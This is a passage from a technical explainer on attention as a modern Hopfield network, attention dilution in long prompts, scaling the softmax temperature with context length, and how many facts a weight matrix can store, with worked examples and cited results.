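patterns, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $K$, $\delta$ and $d$. The paper gives two worked settings, both with $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.001$. In the first, $d=20$, $K=3$ and $c=3.1546$, which guarantees about 7 patterns. In the second, $d=75$, $K=1$ and $c=1.3718$, which guarantees about 11. By comparison, the formula $d/(2\ln d)$ for exact retrieval in the original network gives about 9 patterns at $d=75$.

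"Exponential" therefore describes how fast the guarantee grows, and the guaranteed number is small at these sizes. But it rises to about 460 patterns at $d=128$ with the second setting's $\beta$, $K$ and $\delta$, compared with 13 from the original network's formula. However, attention sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ instead of 1. At $d_k=128$, with keys of length $\sqrt{127}$, the bound is then less than one pattern, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless training has produced longer keys. Since this is only a lower bound, the true capacity could be much higher.

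The other two results concern accuracy, and they do not require random patterns. They depend on the *separation* of a pattern, which is how much better it matches itself than its closest competitor:

$$\Delta_i=x_i^\top x_i-\max_{j\ne i}x_i^\top x_j$$

Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern, $x_i^*$ the fixed point near $x_i$, and $f(\xi)$ the state after one update. The error after that update satisfies

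$$\|f(\xi)-x_i\|\le 2(N-1)M\exp\!\big(-\beta(\Delta_i-2M\max\{\|\xi-x_i\|,\|x_i^*-x_i\|\})\big)$$

The distance from $f(\xi)$ to the fixed point shrinks by the same exponential factor, which is why Ramsauer and colleagues say one update is typically enough. The term subtracted from $\Delta_i$ penalizes a cue that is far from its pattern. If the cue and the fixed point are both within $1/(2\beta M)$ of the pattern, the bound simplifies to $2e(N-1)M\exp(-\beta\Delta_i)$. With 1000 stored patterns, keeping the bound below 1% of $M$ then requires $\beta\Delta_i$ to be at least 13.2. For an attention head whose query nearly equals the right key, this means that key's scaled score has to exceed every other key's by about 13.

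Ramsauer and colleagues argue that such separations are common by calculating that two random vectors with $d$ standard normal components have an expected separation of $d$. This is weak evidence about transformers because their keys come from related words in one text and may closely resemble each other.

### Three kinds of fixed point

What the repeated update converges to depends on how well separated the patterns are.

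- If a pattern is well separated from all the others, there is a fixed point close to it, and the network retrieves that single pattern.
- If several patterns resemble each other but differ from the rest, there can be a fixed point near their average. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a *metastable state*. Even a cue that equals one of the similar patterns converges to it.
- If no pattern is well separated, the network has a single global fixed point near the average of all patterns, and every cue ends up there.

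Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the third case holds whenever $\beta m_{\max}^2<1$, where $m_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any pattern to the average pattern. For the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $m_{\max}^2=\frac12$, so the condition is $\beta<2$. With $\beta=1$, the cue $(0.8,\,0.2)$ moves to $(0.65,\,0.35)$, then to $(0.57,\,0.43)$, and converges to $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

A metastable state can arise with three patterns of length one, where the first two have a dot product of 0.9 and the third is orthogonal to both. With $\beta=10$, the third pattern has its own fixed point, but the first two share a metastable state halfway between them. The first two have separate fixed points only if $\beta$ is above about 20.

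A metastable state fits the definition of a spurious attractor, since it is stable and matches no stored item. It differs from the mixtures in Hopfield's original network, which can combine unrelated patterns. The continuous network also has no equivalent of the reversed patterns. Its softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so every fixed point is a weighted average of stored patterns, as Sargolzaei (2026) points out in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*. The network can still have more energy minima than stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues show that the minima correspond to the peaks of a sum of bell curves, one centred on each pattern, and such a sum can have more peaks than curves.

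An attention head may need to combine information from several tokens, so an average isn't necessarily a failure. Ramsauer and colleagues find that averaging is common among the heads of BERT, an early transformer.

### How far the equivalence goes

The claim that "attention is a Hopfield network" combines several assumptions, and most of them do not hold for a standard transformer.

A Hopfield network repeats its update until it settles, but an attention layer applies it once. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one step is enough when the stored patterns are well separated. Villatoro (2026), in *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics*, gives a result that does not depend on separation. Around each attractor, Villatoro defines a region bounded by a level of the energy and containing no other stationary point. If a query starts in this region, the attention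 step keeps it there, and repeated steps lead to the same attractor as smooth descent on the energy. Outside the region, the two can lead to different attractors. In two-dimensional experiments, Villatoro counted 12,727 starting points where smooth descent and step-by-step versions of it ended at different attractors, all above the region's estimated energy limit.

Repeating the attention update may not be desirable in a transformer. Sargolzaei shows that one update discards any part of the query at right angles to all the stored patterns, and that further updates can bring different queries to the same fixed point. This is the aim of a memory that repairs damaged cues, but a transformer's query carries information about the text that the output should preserve. When Sargolzaei repeated trained attention until it converged, retrieval accuracy fell to near chance, while the output of a single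 step still contained useful information about the query. If the heads had met the separation condition, extra steps should have changed little. The test is imperfect, though, because the values are learned separately, so the output is not the kind of vector that the keys were trained to match. Sargolzaei also cites Smart and colleagues (2025), who found that a single attention step removed noise from a cue better than either exact retrieval of a stored pattern or convergence to a local minimum.

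Dehghani notes that when values differ from keys, the output is still a lookup with softmax weights but not necessarily a step down the Hopfield energy. The guarantees about the weights still hold, and if the correct key receives a weight of $1-\epsilon$, the output differs from that key's value by at most $2\epsilon$ times the length of the longest value. An attention head with separate values is therefore hetero-associative. The guarantees about attractors do not hold, because the output is not a new state of the same memory.

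Successive layers also do not act as repeated steps of one network. Each layer computes its keys with its own learned projections, from vectors that the previous layer has changed, so its energy landscape is different. Between attention steps, the model also adds the attention output to the residual stream, normalises the result and passes it through an MLP. Dehghani concludes that it is accurate to describe attention as a modern Hopfield update, but not to describe a whole transformer as the 1982 network. These theorems do not settle whether a complete model might have attractors for some other reason.

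The stored patterns are the keys of tokens in the context. For models that generate text, Ramsauer and colleagues treat attention as a memory that gains a pattern with every token. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine how queries, keys and values are computed, but they do not hold a list of patterns for the softmax to choose from. A later layer's keys may encode a name that is not in the prompt, such as Naypyidaw, but only if another part of the model has already retrieved it from the weights.

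The theorem therefore does not apply directly to facts stored in the weights, though one could build a network in which it did. Ramsauer and colleagues describe a layer whose stored patterns are fixed parameters, learned in training, and suggest it as a replacement for an ordinary fully connected layer. The MLP layers of standard language models have no softmax to make their hidden units compete, so results about them need a different model of memory.

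### Extensions of the correspondence

Some researchers have tried to narrow the gap by changing the transformer. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, start from a modern Hopfield network with two groups of units. One group holds the state, and the other holds an additional hidden state made up of a score for each stored pattern. Both change gradually. Ordinary attention is the limiting case in which the scores respond instantly to the state, and the state then takes one step of a particular length.

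Masumura and Taki then let the scores respond with a delay. In the resulting transformer, each layer combines its own attention scores with those inherited from the layer before:

$$h_n=\alpha h_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)\,q_nK_n^\top$$

The softmax then acts on $h_n$ instead of the new scores alone. The change adds no trainable parameters. With $\alpha=0.5$, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 22.87 to 20.70 for a small GPT-2 model and from 20.85 to 19.61 for a medium-sized one. The gain was smaller with the more recent LLaMA design, from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same dataset. Masumura and Taki attribute the improvement to the vectors at different positions staying more distinct in deep layers. The results suggest that Hopfield theory is a useful source of designs, but they are not evidence that the modified model settles into stored memories. Masumura and Taki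 acknowledge that its separate key and value weights violate the symmetry required to prove that the energy falls.

The Energy Transformer computes by descending an energy function designed for that purpose, so it has an energy landscape. Researchers had to design a new architecture to get this property, which is a reason not to assume that ordinary transformers have it.

Other work replaces the softmax. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every stored pattern contributes to the result and retrieval is only approximate. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) uses an energy based on sparsemax, a function whose weights also sum to one but can be exactly zero. If the highest score exceeds all the others by at least 1, sparsemax gives it all the weight. In the earlier example with scores of 8 and 2, it would return the pattern $(1,0)$ exactly, where the softmax returned $(0.9975,\,0.0025)$.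 Villatoro reports that Santos and colleagues (2025) unified dense and sparse versions in one framework and proved exact retrieval in one step when the correct pattern's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin. This guarantee does not extend to the softmax attention of standard transformers.

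## Recalling an item from the context

The theorems about modern Hopfield networks apply to an attention head that looks something up in its prompt, such as a capital city named a few pages earlier. They guarantee accurate retrieval if the right key scores higher than every other key by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on the length of the prompt.

### The lead that retrieval requires

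Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens. The right key's dot product with the query exceeds every other key's by $\Delta$, and the other $N-1$ keys all tie. (If the query equals the right key, this lead is the separation $\Delta$ of the previous section.) The right token's attention weight is then

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

With $\beta\Delta=10$, each competitor gets about 1/22,000 of the winner's weight. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, $w$ is about 0.96. In a prompt of 1,000,000 tokens, the competitors together outweigh the winner 45 to 1, and $w$ falls to about 0.02, although neither the query nor the right key has changed.

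The right token keeps half the weight when $\beta\Delta$ equals $\ln(N-1)$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required $\beta\Delta$ by only 2.3, but a standard transformer fixes $\beta$ at $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, so any extra lead has to come from longer or better aligned queries and keys.

The theory also predicts that a head will blend two items that are alike. If a prompt gives phone numbers for two people called Maria, and their scaled scores differ by only 0.2, the head splits its weight between them 55 to 45 and returns roughly the average of the two values. Everyone else in the prompt should get almost no weight, so the head should not return a random other person's number. The blend is in the head's output vector, but the model generates one token at a time, so its answer could be either number or a number with digits from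 both.

### Heads that average and heads that retrieve

Ramsauer and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention in a BERT model that reads 512 tokens at a time. For every head, they found the smallest number of tokens that together receive 90% of its attention weight, then took the median over many texts.

| Tokens sharing 90% of the weight | Where such heads are common |
|---|---|
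| More than 256 | First layer |
| 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |
| 17 to 64 | Last layers |

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT and tracked how the counts changed. Many heads in its middle layers switched to the narrowest group after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. They suggest replacing the broad heads in the first layers, which are probably not failing to retrieve anything, with a fixed bell-shaped average that doesn't depend on the tokens' content.

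They interpret the groups as metastable states of different sizes, but the count is weak evidence for that. It comes from a single attention step, so it doesn't show that repeated steps would stay in the same place. It also doesn't show that the tokens sharing the weight have similar keys, since quite different keys can have the same dot product with a query.

Induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are a clearer case of retrieval because their function is known. If a text contains "Golden Gate" and later "Golden" again, an induction head at the second "Golden" attends to "Gate" and raises the probability that "Gate" comes next. This works only if a head in an earlier layer has already added information to the vector at "Gate" that "Golden" came before it. The key then represents "preceded by Golden" and the value represents "Gate", so the head acts as a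 hetero-associative memory. Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, points out that training could instead align a head's keys and values so that it returns what it matched.

*Retrieval heads* copy requested information from anywhere in a long prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found them with a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. The test counts a head as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token the model is writing. Across about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, only 3% to 6% of heads copied at least a tenth of the hidden sentence on average, and 45% to 73% copied nothing.

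Wu and colleagues then switched off each model's top 50 or so retrieval heads, and every model scored below 50% on the test. Switching off random heads did much less harm. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With the retrieval heads off, a model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

Switching off retrieval heads made little difference when Mistral-7B answered exam and maths questions without writing out its reasoning. Switching them off made its answers considerably worse when it reasoned in steps, because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. This fits the distinction between memory for the context and facts in the weights. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that identifying retrieval heads by copying can miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning.

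The errors fit the Hopfield account less well. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. Researchers call a token that draws heavy attention but carries little information an *attention sink*. The equal-competitor model predicts that a head without a match will spread its weight evenly. A sink works more like an extra stored pattern that the head retrieves when nothing else matches, similar to the all-off state that Hopfield interpreted as recognition that a cue was unfamiliar. Sinks also make the BERT counts harder to interpret, because a head attending to a sink looks as narrow as a head retrieving a single token.

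Other errors were incomplete answers or text that a head had copied from the wrong part of the prompt. These tests hid one sentence in irrelevant text, so they could not show whether a head blends two similar items.

### Dilution in long contexts

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and fixed weights, attention must spread out as the prompt grows. The finite vocabulary keeps the input vectors in a bounded region, and each layer maps a bounded region to another bounded region. The gap between the highest and lowest attention scores is therefore at most some $\delta$, however long the prompt. In a prompt of $N$ tokens, no token's weight can then exceed $e^{\delta}/N$ (with $\beta$ included in the scores), which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

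How soon this matters depends on the gap $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. If these are the scores as they enter the softmax, a head with an average gap can give a single token at most 7% or 8% of its weight at that length. The widest gap in the larger model was 32.74, and a head with that gap could still give one token half its weight among more than a hundred trillion others. The theorem therefore barely constrains the sharpest heads at lengths anyone uses.

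The same researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head attended almost entirely to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the attention on the item with the highest score, but in larger sets that is sometimes the wrong item.

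*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a full language model ranks items separately from how much attention weight it gives them. The prompts list the connections of a graph, and the model has to follow a path from one node to another. Each node on the path has exactly one outgoing connection, so every step is a lookup. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its retrieval heads still placed the right connection among the 5% that received the most attention, but the weight on it fell sharply along with accuracy.

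This is close to what the formula predicts, since the right item keeps a high rank while its weight shrinks. But the top 5% of a thousand connections is fifty, so some wrong connections may also have ranked above the right one, and misranking could have contributed along with dilution.

### Raising β with the length of the prompt

If the lead $\Delta$ stays the same, a head can keep its focus by increasing $\beta$ in proportion to $\log N$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, tested whether a model would learn this rule. He gave a small model a separate learnable multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, and after training the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then built the rule into the softmax by multiplying every score by $s\log N$, where each head learns its own $s$. If the correct item's score leads equal competitors by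 $\Delta$, their total weight is about $N^{1-s\Delta}$ times the correct item's. This ratio shrinks as the prompt grows if $\Delta$ is above $1/s$ and grows if $\Delta$ is below it.

Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then hid sentences such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422" in longer texts. The model with the new softmax still found the number reasonably often at about ten times its training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, the standard model's heads gave the number almost no attention. Models that gave the number more attention also answered correctly more often.

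Dilution may not explain all of this difference. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a constant in the models' position encoding, which represents each token's position, by a factor of 50 without retraining. The standard model then did worse even on short texts. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that the new softmax helped with almost every position encoding tested, but some encodings worked much better than others with or without it.

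*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified model, $\log N$ is the critical rate for scaling $\beta$ with context length $N$. Each token has a dot product of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, and $\beta=\gamma\log N$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention becomes nearly uniform in long contexts and the tokens' vectors collapse towards one another. If $\gamma$ is above it, each token attends only to itself and receives no information from the others. The threshold is where $\beta\Delta=\log N$, with $\Delta=1-\rho$.

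The rule changes when the competitors do not tie. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the number $n(t)$ of keys whose scores are within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. They prove that the critical value of $\beta$ grows as

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln n(t)}{t}$$

For competitors with equal scores, this gives $\ln N/\Delta$, as before. A few close competitors can raise $\Lambda$ more than a million distant ones. If a million keys score 5 below the top key, $\Lambda$ is about 2.8. Adding two keys that score only 0.1 below it raises $\Lambda$ to about 11. By this measure, telling the two Marias apart can require a much higher $\beta$ than ignoring a long irrelevant document.

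Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rates. If the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the highest one rises as the prompt gets longer, and Chen and colleagues show that it is enough for $\beta$ to grow as $\sqrt{\log N}$. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) uses a similar rate and reports generalization to at least 16 times the training length. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), Bruno, Chen and colleagues place random keys on a sphere, so some competitors fall closer to the query as the prompt gets longer. In five dimensions, $\beta$ must then grow as $\sqrt N$, which is about 32-fold between a thousand tokens and a million. Under the $\log N$ rule, it only doubles over that range.

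| Competing scores | Critical growth of $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| All equally far behind | $\log N$ |
| Independent draws from a bell curve | $\sqrt{\log N}$ |
| Random keys on a sphere in $d$ dimensions | $N^{2/(d-1)}$ |

The rate also differs between trained models. Hayase and Karakida repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT model and found that $(\log N)^{0.4}$ to $(\log N)^{0.5}$ fitted the learned multipliers better than $\log N$. Qwen-7B-Chat, at two and four times its training length, predicted best with multipliers of $(\log N)^{2}$ to $(\log N)^{2.5}$. Estimates of $\Lambda$ from the attention scores alone also gave powers above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for GPT. The equal-competitor formula explains why longer prompts need a higher $\beta$, but the rate of increase depends on how a model's scores are distributed.

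### From one head to the whole model

A model may still be able to recall an item that receives little attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.02 of its weight to the right token and spreads the rest evenly over a million others. If all the value vectors have length one and point in random directions, those of the other tokens largely cancel out, and their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.001. The right token contributes a vector of length 0.02, which is twenty times larger, and a later layer could in principle amplify it. Real values cancel less completely, and the signal also has to stand out from everything else in the residual stream.

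Models also combine many heads. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that attended to the needed text in every context tested, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases. When they switched off a few of the strongest heads, models often recalled only part of the hidden sentence, such as the sandwich it mentioned but not the park. The failure of one head may therefore remove a detail from the model's answer or have no effect.

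Raising $\beta$ in every head has a drawback, because it also sharpens heads that average usefully and heads that have ranked the wrong item first. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports gains on long-context tasks from models with sharper attention, but Ye and colleagues got little from sharpening models that had already been trained. Their own method uses the retrieval heads to select relevant tokens at each step and raises those tokens' scores in all heads, which increases $\Delta$ for the selected tokens only. These are the percentages of paths that Qwen3-32B followed correctly:

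| Length in tokens | Unmodified | All scores sharpened | Selected tokens raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 82 | 79 |
| 8,000 | 67 | 68 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 32,000 | 21 | 19 | 33 |

The gains suggest that dilution causes some of the errors, though most paths still failed at 32,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-8B correctly followed 1% of paths at that length without the method and 2% with it.

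Both models nominally handle prompts of 128,000 tokens, and Ye and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B does well on RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. Following a path is harder partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each lookup right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets four in a row right only 66% of the time. The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these scores are not evidence of how well the best current models recall items from long prompts.

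## How many facts a weight matrix can hold

The simplest theory of how a model stores facts in its weights treats a layer as a linear associative memory, a single matrix $W$ that holds all its associations together. Mathematicians have worked out how many associations such a matrix can hold under idealized conditions, and other researchers have measured how much information trained language models hold.

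### Scoring the answers

If Hebb's rule fills the matrix, so that $W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, interference almost always keeps the output $Wk_i$ from equalling a stored value exactly. The theory therefore gives every possible answer $j$ a score, and counts an association as stored if the right answer has the highest one:

$$s_{ji}=v_j^\top W k_i,\qquad s_{ii}>s_{ji}\ \text{ for all } j\neq i$$

A language model scores its possible next tokens in much the same way. Under this criterion, a memory can tolerate a lot of interference, as long as no wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

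Suppose all vectors have length one, and the keys for Myanmar and Laos have a dot product of 0.7. If the values for Naypyidaw and Vientiane are at right angles, the cue Myanmar gives Naypyidaw a score of 1 and Vientiane a score of 0.7, so the answer is right. Now add Cambodia and Phnom Penh. Cambodia's key has a dot product of 0.5 with Myanmar's, and the value for Phnom Penh has a dot product of 0.8 with the value for Vientiane and 0 with the value for Naypyidaw. The cue Myanmar then gives these scores:

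| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Naypyidaw | 1 |
| Vientiane | 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.10 |
| Phnom Penh | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06 |

The memory now returns "Vientiane". *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) describes a failure of this kind with three items. The cause is Hebb's rule rather than a lack of space, because a different matrix could map three linearly independent keys to any three values exactly.

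### From $d$ associations to $d^2$

Most of the theory assumes random keys and values. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) notes that two random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.016 when $d=4096$.

Cabannes and colleagues studied memories with many inputs but few possible answers, only five in most of their experiments. A wrong answer's score is then the sum of the key overlaps of all the inputs that share that answer. With $p$ inputs and five answers, about $p/5$ terms of size $1/\sqrt d$ typically add up to about $\sqrt{p/(5d)}$. This sum stays well below 1 only if $p$ is at most of order $d$. The matrix has $d^2$ weights but stores only about $d/\ln d$ associations. Most of the weights don't help, because with five answers the scores depend on $W$ only through the five vectors $v_j^\top W$.

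In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani and colleagues (2024) studied the case where each input has a different answer. The interference in a wrong answer's score is then a sum of about $p$ terms of the form $(v_j^\top v_l)(k_l^\top k_i)$. Each term is a product of two small overlaps, so its size is about $1/d$, and the sum is about $\sqrt p/d$, which stays small until $p$ approaches $d^2$. Nichani and colleagues proved that Hebb's rule stores every association correctly if $d^2$ exceeds a constant times $p(\ln p)^4$.

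They extended the result to an MLP, whose capacity grows with its width times the embedding dimension, so a wider layer can make up for a smaller embedding dimension. They also analysed a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. In each case, the number of facts the model can store is proportional to its number of parameters, up to powers of a logarithm.

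### The exact limit

For a single matrix with random Gaussian keys and values, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, removed this vagueness. They proved that the limit is

$$\frac{p\ln p}{d^2}=\frac12$$

If this load is below ½, the probability that some matrix gets every association right approaches one as $d$ grows, but above ½ no matrix gets them all right. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold for an easier version of the problem, in which each key has a separate list of wrong answers.

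The limit above is the point at which the best wrong answer scores as high as the right one. If right answers score about 1, the scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt p/d$. The largest of $p$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong answer scores about $\sqrt{2p\ln p}/d$. Setting this equal to 1 gives the limit.

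This calculation leaves open whether another matrix could store more facts. To prove that none can, Barnfield and colleagues rewrote the condition $s_{ii}>s_{ji}$ as a requirement that $W$ have a positive inner product with the matrix $(v_i-v_j)k_i^\top$. When the number of facts exceeds the limit, some combination of these matrices with positive coefficients adds up to zero. The inner product of $W$ with that combination would have to be both positive and zero, so no suitable $W$ exists.

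The table gives the results for $d=4096$, where the matrix has 16.8 million weights.

| Type of memory | Largest $p\ln p/d^2$ | Associations |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal keys | | 4,096 |
| Hebb's rule | 1/8 | 174,000 |
| Best possible matrix | 1/2 | 628,000 |
| Best possible matrix, with conjectured correction | 0.70 | 861,000 |

The last row is there because the theorem applies as $d$ goes to infinity, and real matrices approach the limit very slowly. In simulations by both groups, matrices of moderate size stored more than the formula allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the limit is closer to

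$$d^2=p\,(2\ln p-3\ln\ln p)$$

and their simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97 where the conjecture has −3. At $d=4096$, this correction raises the capacity by more than a third, and smaller unknown terms could change it further.

Later layers can refine the output of a layer in the middle of a model, so that layer doesn't have to determine the final answer. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also considered a weaker criterion, in which the right answer has to score above the average of its strongest competitors. If these are the top 1%, the limit has no logarithmic factor and is about $0.12\,d^2$ associations, with a vanishing share of failures. At $d=4096$ that is about 2.1 million associations, but the top 1% then contains about 20,000 candidates.

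### How the best matrix beats Hebb's rule

Hebb's rule makes the scores of right answers fluctuate as much as those of wrong ones. With 174,000 associations at $d=4096$, the right answers score 9.8 on average, measured in standard deviations of the wrong answers' scores, and the best wrong answer for a typical key scores about 4.9. That gap is wide for a typical key, but among so many keys, a few have both an unusually low score for the right answer and an unusually high score for a wrong one. Past 174,000 associations, Hebb's rule at first fails on a minority of keys. With 400,000 associations, the bell-curve approximation predicts about 4% errors, while the best matrix would make none.

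The best matrix avoids the fluctuations. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with $d=150$ and found that the wrong answers' scores still followed a bell curve, but the right answers' scores were in its upper tail. Their theory predicts that, as $p$ grows, nearly all the right answers' scores will be just above $\sqrt{2\ln p}$, where the highest wrong score lies.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists by repairing Hebb's rule. They apply the rule to some of the coordinates of each key and value, and identify the associations that fail or only narrowly succeed. For each of these, they use the remaining coordinates to add an extra outer product, weighted by how far the association falls short. The share of coordinates used for repairs approaches zero as the number of associations $p$ grows, but the share in the proof is $1/(\ln p)^{1/8}$, which is still 72% for 628,000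 associations, so the construction is not a practical way to store facts.

A full memory is fragile because its margins are thin. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that, as the load approaches ½, the matrices that store every association become nearly identical except for their overall scale. Rounding the weights or adding an association could then easily break an existing one.

Recall from a full memory also depends on an accurate cue. If a reworded question produces a key whose cosine with the stored key is $c$, the right answer's score falls to $c$ times its original value, while the spread of the wrong answers' scores stays about the same. The theorems do not cover this case, but the bell-curve approximation suggests that the limit falls from $\frac12$ to about $c^2/2$ for typical associations. With $c=0.7$, a matrix with $d=4096$ could hold about 324,000 associations, roughly half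 as many as with perfect cues.

### Bits per parameter in trained models

To compare the theorem with measurements, one can convert the capacity it gives into bits. Picking one of $p$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 p$ bits, so $p$ associations contain $p\log_2 p$ bits. At a load of ½, this is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or 0.72 bits per weight, for a matrix of any size. The conjectured correction raises this to about 1.0 at $d=4096$.

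In the best-known measurement for facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on synthetic facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives their result as about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reached 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences. A model cannot predict new random sequences from old ones, so any reduction in the number of bits it needs to encode its training sequences must come from memorization. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the total reduction grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

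Later experiments of this type have given lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and much smaller transformers, the smallest of which memorized about 4,900 bits. Across 96 training runs, capacity grew by 0.78 bits for each additional parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.0 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound because training was short and the measure ignores sequences the adapter only partly learned.

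| Source | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem for one matrix | Random associations | 0.72 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Synthetic facts | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Synthetic facts | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences | at least 2.0 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 |

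The measured values vary almost fivefold, so no single constant fits all transformers. But they are of the same order as the theoretical limit, which suggests that trained models can use their weights quite efficiently. This is only weak evidence that they store facts in linear memories, because any scheme that uses a roughly constant number of weights per bit would produce a similar pattern.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 700 million facts of 20 bits each. But most facts do not appear a thousand times in ordinary text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

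### Real keys and answers

The theorem treats the keys and values as given. For 628,000 associations at $d=4096$, they contain 5.1 billion numbers, about 300 times as many as the matrix. In a language model, earlier layers have to compute the keys, which also uses parameters.

Real keys are also not random, since related subjects tend to have similar vectors. The limit stays the same if the keys come from a bell curve that is wider in some directions than in others, because, as Giorlandino and colleagues point out, a change of coordinates restores the original problem. Tight clusters are harder, because when two people have almost the same key but different birthplaces, the matrix must produce different outputs from nearly identical inputs.

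Training can also arrange the embeddings to make storage easier. When Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti let their model learn its embeddings, it mapped 100 inputs to five answers without error in two dimensions. It did this by moving each input's vector close to its answer's vector. Learned embeddings can also encode relations between facts, which a count of separate associations leaves out.

The assumption that every answer is a different single token is also false. A typical vocabulary is too small for 628,000 different answers, so a layer might instead retrieve a vector that later layers convert into several tokens. Many facts also share an answer, such as London as a birthplace, so they contain fewer bits than calculated. The interference from facts that share an answer adds up, as it does in the memories with only five answers.

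A model also has to find the right key in a text. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, trained a one-layer transformer to pick out one informative token from a sequence and map it to its answer. With short sequences, a few steps of gradient descent can reach nearly the best possible capacity with only slightly more examples than facts. Longer sequences require more examples or larger embeddings, which means fewer facts per parameter.

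### Rare facts and the choice of optimizer

The capacity theorem requires every association to be right, common or rare, but training gives more weight to common ones. Frequencies in text roughly follow a power law, with the $i$-th most common item appearing in proportion to $i^{-a}$. The first step of gradient descent on a large batch stores each association with a strength proportional to its frequency. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti show that this weighting is inefficient for memories with few answers. With $a=2$, making $d$ 16 times larger only halves the error rate. If the matrix instead stores roughly the $d$ most common associations with equal strength and ignores the rest, the same increase cuts the error rate to about a sixteenth.

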